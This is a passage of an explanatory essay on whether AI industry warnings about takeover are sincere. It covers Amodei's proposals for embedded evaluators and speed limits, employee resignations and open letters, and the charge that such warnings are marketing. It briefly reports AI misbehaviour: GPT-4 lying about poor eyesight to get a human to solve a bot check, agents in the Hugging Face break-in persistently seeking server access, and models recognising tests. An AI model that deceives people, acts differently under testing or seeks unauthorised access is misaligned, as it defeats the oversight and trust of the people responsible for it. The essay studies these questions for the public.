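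Amodei saw little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently by themselves. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

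His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Banks already work alongside embedded supervisors in this way.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
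- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while allowing for the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. According to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings without the company interfering in the text. The same article describes checkpoints for the second step. For example, a model that could escape ordinary containment would need certification before its developer went further.

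On 12 September Anthropic promised to let outsiders inspect its work, but left limits on the speed of development to agreements that did not exist. Inspection does not slow development by itself. The promise still matters because companies that distrust one another are unlikely to honour a speed limit that nobody can verify.

### What the replies had in common

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within days, but for different parts of it. Altman made the same commitment on evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Musk expected companies to hold back releases. Hassabis linked the essay to his July proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test models before release. When he made that proposal, he warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' understanding of it. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI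 but now works for Anthropic, said he loved the essay.

Smaller companies had more doubts. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, said dominant companies were asking to bend competition rules and write the rules for everyone else, calling this "a cartel by any other name". Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July break-in, said a handful of laboratories would not solve AI safety behind closed doors, but he asked to join Anthropic's evaluators. Both men objected mainly to who would be in charge, and neither objection depends on AI being harmless.

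David Sacks asked why companies that feared superintelligence didn't simply agree not to build it. The familiar objection that less careful rivals would carry on applies only to a company that stops alone, not to the agreement Sacks described. Competition law makes some agreements between rivals risky, which is why Amodei asked for government support. Altman replied that he thought companies could begin without an exemption from that law, which weakens the excuse.

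Huang suspected that some companies wanted relief from existing laws, including liability for harm their products cause. Amodei did want flexibility on competition law, but he later wrote, in November, that complying with new AI rules should not shield a company from lawsuits.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that commentators' reactions to the proposed slowdown ranged from calling it a publicity stunt before Anthropic sold shares to the public, to calling it far too weak for the danger. He argues that a slowdown seemed feasible partly because two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were well ahead of everyone else. If so, the people best placed to propose a slowdown could also expect to keep their lead during it.

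### From inspection to speed limits

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety requirements that set the pace of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, the government could block models that testers judged unsafe, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

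Anthropic has imposed a shorter, 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which, unlike the evaluators, directly slows it down.

Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI's benefits are large. He believes developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also reports that laboratories have let evaluators in without giving them the same access as employees, because companies have intellectual property to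 protect.

In November, OpenAI proposed a different way to measure the pace. It published figures showing how the perplexity of its models had fallen over time and called on others to publish theirs, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. A shared measure could help rivals agree on a limit, but it would not slow development by itself.

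### Companies that mostly use AI

The eight companies in the table all build AI or supply companies that do. Most large companies only use AI, and they write little about its dangers. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the world's 100 largest companies by stock market value in December 2025 and a random 100 of those ranked from 101 to 1,000. It estimates that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000, plus or minus eight percentage points, publicly acknowledged no AI risk at all. Among the largest 100, the figure was 32 per cent.

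To get these figures, they searched each company's website and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. They also emailed the companies to invite corrections, though only 16 replied. A language model screened almost 14,000 search results, and a person decided which documents to keep. The final 539 included an annual report from every company. The model then compared passages about AI with a list of 24 risks, and a person checked every classification. The test was easy to pass, because a company only had to recognise a risk, not describe any response to it.

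Saeri and colleagues compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts, who had rated how severe the same 24 risks would be between 2025 and 2030. Almost no company acknowledged three of the risks that the experts considered most severe: dangerous capabilities (such as deceiving people or spreading to other machines), competition that pushes safety aside, and the concentration of power in those who control advanced AI. But weapons and cyberattacks, which the experts also rated among the worst, were among the five risks that companies mentioned most, along with discrimination and fraud.

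Even among companies in the sample that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the more familiar risk of discrimination, while 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. The sample contains only publicly listed companies, so it leaves out several developers of the most capable models. Including Anthropic and OpenAI would have raised the share of developers that acknowledged misalignment, but two companies would barely change the estimate for the largest 1,000.

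Mentions of AI risk in company filings have risen quickly. Public companies in the United States must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities in an annual report called a 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings and found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. A close reading of statements from 50 companies found mostly legal and competitive worries, such as uncertain regulation, often in generic language. A quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business.

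British companies show a similar pattern. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. Only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports described how the harm might occur and what the company was doing about it.

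None of Jaworski and Sutton's ten categories covers loss of control, so their classification could have missed warnings about it. They also let the model invent its own labels for about 100 passages, and every label fitted within the ten categories. The sample was small, and the model agreed poorly with a human reader about which category a passage belonged to, but nothing in the sample suggests that British companies were warning shareholders about takeover.

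### What silence can and cannot prove

An executive may privately fear an AI takeover and still have good reasons to leave it out of a filing. A 10-K covers risks particular to the company, whereas a takeover would hurt every company. A false or incomplete filing can also lead to lawsuits or criminal charges, so lawyers tend to favour cautious wording that resembles other companies' filings. Saeri and colleagues add that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, perhaps to keep an advantage over competitors.

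Mentions are equally poor evidence of what a company believes. A company can add a sentence about AI because its competitors have, or because the regulator has asked for more disclosure. Executives also tend to express their personal views elsewhere. Some at Microsoft and Google signed the 2023 extinction statement under their own names, which a search of annual reports would not find. Nearly all of these documents predate the Hugging Face break-in, so they don't reflect any response to it.

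Companies' silence about takeover is much better evidence about whether they promote the fear, because promotion has to be public to work. If large companies were using takeover fears to influence customers or governments, some of that effort should appear in the documents where they describe AI to the public. The three studies found companies discussing legal trouble, fraud and competitors instead. The studies cannot rule out persuasion in private meetings or through trade groups, but they do not support the idea that large companies in general spread fear of takeover.

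### Size, business model or founders?

A company's size does not predict whether it warns of takeover. Alphabet and Nvidia are both among the largest companies in the world, but the head of Alphabet's AI laboratory warns of takeover, while Nvidia's Huang scoffs at it. The leaders of Cohere and Hugging Face, which are far smaller, attacked the idea of a few laboratories controlling safety.

A company's business model is a better guide to whether it warns of takeover or dismisses it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all train frontier models, while Nvidia and Amazon earn a great deal from selling computing power to companies that train them. A slowdown would directly threaten those sales. Meta is an exception, since it also trains large models but Zuckerberg spent years dismissing the fear of takeover. Musk rents data centres to Anthropic and still endorses its call for a slower pace,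 though his version would let research continue at full speed.

The founders' history explains more of these cases. Altman and Musk both described AI as a threat to humanity before they started OpenAI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, three years before Google bought the company. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Zuckerberg, Huang and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, built their companies around social networking, graphics chips and online shopping, and came to advanced AI later. Suleyman's move to Microsoft, which has no such history, is a useful test of this explanation, and he still speaks there about AI systems tampering with their own reasoning.

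This argument rests on only eight companies, and their founders' beliefs are hard to separate from their business models. People who expected AI to become extremely powerful had a reason both to fear it and to build it, so they tended to found the companies that now train frontier models. Semafor reporter Reed Albergotti concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". That is one reporter's impression, but it is supported by the fact that several of these leaders had their fears before they had companies to promote. A sincere fear can still become useful to a company later.

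## Why do AI company employees warn, and what does it cost them?

Employees' warnings are a better test of sincerity than chief executives' warnings, because employees can lose their jobs or shares by speaking out. Speaking out can therefore be a costly signal, which is an act that gives evidence of a belief because someone without the belief would lose a lot by doing it. The economist Michael Spence explained this logic in 1973 using job applicants. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course was useless, as long as less able people would find it too hard to finish.

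Suppose one in ten employees who fear a takeover would give up their shares over it, but only one in a hundred of those who don't fear one would. Seeing an employee give up shares should then multiply an observer's odds that the fear is real by ten, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the size of the sacrifice matters less than how rarely an insincere person would make it. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years have less use for shares that pay out later, so giving them up is less heroic but a better sign of what they believe.

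An employee's interests only partly overlap with the company's. If publicity or a new law helps the company, an engineer benefits mainly through shares, but an engineer who embarrasses the company may be the only person to lose a job over it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because, he said, he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. Soon afterwards, he put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. In May, Vox reported that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The New York Times valued them at roughly $1.7 million.

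Sam Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the agreements, so Kokotajlo kept his shares. His refusal is still strong evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

The agreements also make the silence of other former employees hard to interpret, because anyone who had signed could not safely criticise OpenAI even if they had reason to.

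Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and urged the company to put safety first. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, a rival. His criticism may have been as sincere as Kokotajlo's, but his resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity because he went on to similar work and what he gave up is not public.

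In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". The risks they listed ranged from entrenched inequality to loss of control and extinction. The Hill reported their argument that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments lacked effective oversight. But confidentiality agreements, they said, stopped them from speaking. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbade criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". They also wanted a way to report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and outside experts, but did not ask anyone to slow down AI development.

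Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any of the companies to sign openly. An anonymous signature carries little risk for the signer, so it is weaker evidence of conviction, but it suggests that people inside OpenAI expected trouble if they signed openly.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

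Two years later, Nanda signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

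The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to set the pace of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Some people signed while thinking that AI should continue at full speed for now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down "to survive".

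Most of these people lost very little by signing. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both issued supportive statements, quoted in Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The day after publication, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

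A signature is weaker evidence of personal conviction when the signer's company approves of the text. Engineers take a risk when they sign a text against their employer's wishes, but they may even gain by signing one that their boss has also signed. OpenAI also helped word the letter, so it reflects what the company would accept as well as what its staff feared. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the result "softpedaling". He objected especially to the opening, which says that a better future "is not guaranteed", even though many experts think AI might destroy civilisation.

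The endorsements put OpenAI and Anthropic on record as accepting that the world may need to slow AI down, which makes it harder for them to call the idea absurd later. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, valued the letter for establishing "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. People who privately favour a slowdown are more likely to say so once they know their counterparts at rival companies agree.

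The proportion of staff who signed varied by company. Mowshowitz cites a count by Andrew Trask, who found 546 signatories at Anthropic, or 9.8 per cent of its staff, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Anthropic's share may be higher because worried people choose to work there, or because signing is easiest where the chief executive has signed. Meta declined to comment on the letter, so its employees may have needed more courage to sign.

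Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Based on Trask's staff numbers, the share is about half that. Even on Wang's estimate, at least nine in ten employees did not sign. Some may have disagreed with the letter and others may never have considered it, so we can't tell from the letter what most AI company employees think.

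### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. In posts quoted by NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he added that executives softened their language for the press but expressed fear in private. He called for the work to be done under different conditions, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

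Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay for six to receive any shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quoted him as saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The value of the shares he gave up is not public. Most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when Anthropic went public in November, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), though staying two more months would have earned Coxon only part of what longer-serving staff held.

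Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University in November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked whether they hurt his credibility. Coxon called them "blood money" but declined to give them up, saying, "I like money, bro." The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that after widespread ridicule he promised to give everything he made from them to AI safety organisations. The exchange makes him look less self-denying, but it doesn't make his warning look insincere, because the ban he had suggested would probably have reduced the value of the shares he held.

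Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so. His resignation is therefore evidence of what he expects, and of what he says his colleagues expect, not of wrongdoing at the company.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed part of that account the same week but did not resign. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

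Hubinger asked for nothing in that reply and, as far as is publicly known, gave up nothing. Even so, the admission about alignment is better evidence of his motives than the percentage, because an employee who only wanted to flatter Anthropic could have described the danger and then said the company had it under control. But Amodei also speaks openly about loss of control, so Hubinger was unlikely to shock his employer.

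### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October. Balesni had written publicly, while working there, that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. The company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Its security staff had asked to see their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear.

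The researchers published a letter disputing the company's account. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors and to make sure people could still monitor the most advanced models. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". Korbak, who was told he had mishandled contact with the outside group METR, said in the same article that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that it had found a further breach of trust, which it did not describe, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) carries OpenAI's full statement.

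Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Some evidence favours OpenAI. Korbak had earlier posted that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did but very happy that it let him say so. If the researchers are right, they lost their jobs because of their safety work. Colleagues who believe them will expect worse consequences for speaking out, even if OpenAI is telling the truth.

### Can warning pay?

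People who leave with a warning can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that oppose AI companies, according to Big Technology, an industry newsletter. Kokotajlo found a large audience for *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote about superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed, published a widely read essay on the same subject and started an investment fund that grew to more than a billion dollars.

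Those rewards were uncertain when the employees left, whereas the shares were already theirs or soon would be. A wish for fame also doesn't easily explain Coxon's timing, because he could have waited two months, collected his first Anthropic shares and published the same posts. Losing the shares made a better story, but his posts had already drawn more than 115 million views when Mills reported the loss. Most departures don't give such clear evidence of motive. Mills notes that researchers who resigned over safety earlier, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after receiving their shares.

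Current employees can warn about AI while growing rich from it. Many at Anthropic cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so they have good reason to care about the share price. If a slowdown would lower that price, employees who support one are arguing against their own financial interests. But a slowdown that bound every company might protect the leading companies' position, and asking for tools that governments may never use poses little threat to anyone's shares. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces their personal stake, though people who plan to give shares to charity still want them to be valuable.

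### Does agreement among insiders count?

Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's early staff joined because they thought developing AI safely was the most important work they could do. Some employees were therefore already worried when they joined, and they have been talking to one another ever since, so their warnings are not independent evidence. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told WIRED that his colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time". That may reflect what they all saw in the models, or simply what they heard from one another.

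This selection makes the employees' agreement weaker evidence of danger, but it also makes it less likely that companies taught them to be afraid. Some signatories say the work itself changed their minds. Matthew Rahtz, who had tested AI capabilities for three years at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". The AI Impacts survey is a better check because it reached researchers across the field, and it also found widespread concern. Hubinger is more pessimistic than its typical respondent, because his estimate of more than 10 per cent covers only extinction within the next decade.

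A sincere warning can still be wrong. Employees know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave and how quickly they are improving. Coxon's remark that models now routinely recognise tests draws on this kind of knowledge, and other researchers can check it. His forecast of extinction is about systems that don't exist yet. He told CNN that current models pose "no risk of extinction", and nobody has watched a superintelligence escape control. Employees' experience makes them better judges of how soon such a system might arrive than of what it would do. Part of Coxon's forecast will be testable soon, since he expects that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027.

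## Do takeover warnings help companies sell products and raise money?

An employee who gives up shares over a fear of takeover is probably sincere, but the employer may still profit when newspapers report that fear. Many critics go further and say that companies warn of takeover because doing so makes their products look powerful, which attracts customers, investors and staff. The evidence for this marketing claim is fairly good for publicity and for how OpenAI and Anthropic attracted early staff and backers, but poor for sales. No known study has measured whether takeover warnings cause anyone to buy an AI product or invest in an AI company.

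### Danger as proof of power

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He had in mind mainly academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts and then condemned the technology for what it was supposedly about to do. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the word to AI industry insiders. He argues that when they say AI could wipe out humanity, they are also saying that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment.

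Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (*Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, 2026, quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). The technology critic Paris Marx thinks doomsday talk makes the products "appear far more capable than they are in practice" (*The media has the AI threat all wrong*, 2026). Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, writes that a customer might conclude that if AI can end civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails" (*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026).

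Few industries have tried to sell products by warning that they are dangerous. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking, and decided to ask for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts such companies, which sowed doubt about the risks of their products, with AI companies that publicise theirs. The difference makes some commercial sense, because the risk of lung cancer doesn't make cigarettes more appealing, whereas the abilities that could make an AI system dangerous, such as planning, persuading and writing code, are largely the ones that customers pay for. This makes it hard for an AI company to describe the danger without also promoting its product.

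But takeover also requires misalignment, and customers don't want software that ignores their instructions. In Exame's *Seria o AIpocalipse uma grande campanha de marketing?* (2026), a communications strategist observes that people would distrust a carmaker that admitted its car might choose its own destination, yet thinks the same admission about AI fascinates them. Fascination may be enough to make someone try a chatbot, but a bank deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its accounts needs to know that the agent will obey. The marketing claim is therefore a better explanation for warnings about AI's abilities than for warnings that it may disobey.

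Seymour also argues that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own. He says researchers see a regular pattern in its output, call the pattern a goal, and then treat the goal as the cause of the behaviour. If he is right, people who warn of takeover credit the product with a power it lacks. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face kept seeking access to its servers, and Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion whether or not the agents had goals.

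### Publicity, money, staff and trust

Publicity is the easiest gain to see. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a document about the model's training, failures and safety tests. The card described how GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the card omitted the prompts and other help that people gave the model. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others repeated the story to large audiences. Quanta Magazine suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". OpenAI didn't stage the test, which was run by an outside research group, but OpenAI chose how to describe it.

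According to the introduction to Marx's essay *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026), stories of rogue agents also "impress potential investors". Anthropic's funding history gives this some support. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both fund work on existential risk, invested early. They were already worried, but they probably found Anthropic more attractive because it shared their fears.

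Most later investors had a simpler reason to buy. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2025)), says investors are promised AI that can do a worker's job, so that the employer keeps half the salary and pays the other half to the AI company. Doctorow says the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that this growth story is worth $13 trillion. AI would have to be capable and cheap to fulfil that promise, but it would not have to be able to escape human control. In a debate prompted by the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech*, its author said that if companies had ever needed doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, "they definitely don't anymore".

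Fear of AI has probably helped companies more with recruitment. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who advises OpenAI, told Gulf News that doomsday arguments tempt AI companies because they help "recruit certain types of folks". Worry about AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, and it later drew many early employees to Anthropic. Nobody has measured how much this appeal matters compared with high pay and interesting work. But people who join a company because they fear AI may resign publicly when they think the company has become reckless, as Jacob Coxon did.

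A company that admits to danger can also present itself as the one to trust. Columnist Parmy Olson points out in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that studies since the 1940s have found arguments more persuasive when the speaker acknowledges their weaknesses, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. That research makes the idea plausible, but telling customers that your industry might kill them is more extreme than admitting a weakness.

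Anthropic has advertised its trustworthiness. Its Super Bowl commercials of February 2026 mocked the idea of advertisements inside chatbots. Sam Altman called them "funny" but "clearly dishonest", in what Fortune (2026) described as a fight over "brand, trust, safety narratives". In July Anthropic ran a commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI. According to *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026), it implied that the technology could kill everyone. The article appeared two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the commercial was not a response to it.

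### GPT-2

The first famous case of a company withholding a language model came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text with unusual fluency. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others online and write spam. These were fears of misuse, and OpenAI did not suggest that GPT-2 might escape.

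OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had built and released their own copy. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from a version half its size. A group at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Outsiders had confirmed that misuse was possible, but not that the full model was much more dangerous than the versions already available.

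Olson writes that "nothing happened" after GPT-2's release, except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building. That curiosity was useful to a young research organisation. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, but there is no evidence that the alarm over GPT-2 influenced the deal, which also gave Microsoft a large customer for its data centres and access to OpenAI's technology.

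OpenAI may have been sincere despite the lack of misuse, because a staged release lets a company find out whether a danger is real while it can still withdraw the model. But the episode shows that a company can get worldwide attention by warning of a danger that turns out to be small. Dario Amodei, then a research director at OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and seven years later his own company also withheld a model.

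### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a "large increase in capabilities", according to a statement quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that the company said the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". Some were zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic feared that criminals would use the model to find such flaws and break into computers, so this too was a warning about misuse.

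Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners access to Mythos so that they could repair their own systems and widely used open-source software first. Business Insider counted 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. Anthropic gave the participants $100 million in credits for using Mythos and donated another $4 million to open-source security, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

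Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in an interview for the podcast *Core Memory*. He said some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and fear was probably the most effective way to justify it. He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, announces that he is about to drop it, and then sells chosen customers a shelter for $100 million. The comparison is unfair about the price, because Platformer says Anthropic was giving away $100 million in credits, though free credits are a common way to win customers. It is fairer in suggesting that Anthropic had produced both the threat and the best available defence.

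Altman had reasons to belittle a rival's model, and he had warned of existential risk himself in 2023. In the same interview he conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that companies would have to release very dangerous models differently. In September OpenAI limited access to the full cyberattack abilities of its GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic's sharpest critic had therefore adopted a restriction like the one on Mythos within five months, whether that restriction was only marketing or also a precaution.

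Outside evidence suggests that Mythos was a real advance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that an early version of Mythos could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more, which is close to the limit of what METR's tests can measure. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, was about 12 hours. METR was measuring general ability, so its result does not confirm how many vulnerabilities Mythos found. But Platformer reports that the model's skill at finding them came from general improvements rather than special training in cybersecurity, which would make METR's result relevant. Willison, who has disclosed no stake in Anthropic's launch, wrote in April that restricting the model "sounds necessary to me".

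Claims about software flaws are also easier to check than forecasts of extinction. A company can test whether a reported flaw is real, and if Anthropic's partners had found mostly false alarms, they would have had little reason to buy the model later. But the partners were not entirely impartial. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic.

Anthropic gained worldwide publicity and gave some of the world's richest companies a reason to try its best model, but it temporarily gave up any income from selling that model to everyone else. No public figures distinguish the sales gained through the restricted release from the sales lost.

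The claim that warnings work as marketing fits Mythos well, because its ability to find flaws made it both dangerous and valuable. The claim also fits GPT-2, whose fluent writing was both the worry and the achievement. But we can learn little from either case about takeover warnings, where the danger is that the customer might lose control of the product.

### Where the sales pitch should appear

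If takeover warnings helped sell AI, companies would presumably use them in advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials encourage people to let AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Anthropic's commercial about hard questions is an exception.

Serazio thinks the cosy advertisements and the doomsday talk together help sell AI, because people must believe it is powerful and also feel comfortable with it in their lives. He may be right about the effect, but if a book club commercial and an extinction warning both count as evidence of the same sales pitch, it is hard to imagine an advertisement that would count as evidence against it.

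Competitors' behaviour is a better test of whether the warnings help sales. Nvidia, Amazon and Meta would also profit if people thought AI was enormously powerful, and they could easily issue the same warnings. Yet Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls the warnings irresponsible, and Amazon talks about progress and safety going together. This suggests that these companies think the warnings do them more harm than good, although they may have overlooked an effective way to sell AI.

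In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling" and asks the leading laboratories to behave like normal makers of consumer products by explaining the benefits, justifying the costs and affirming that they don't intend to cause existential damage. His advice is sensible for a company that is exaggerating, but an executive who really thinks AI might escape control could follow it only by hiding a danger from customers.

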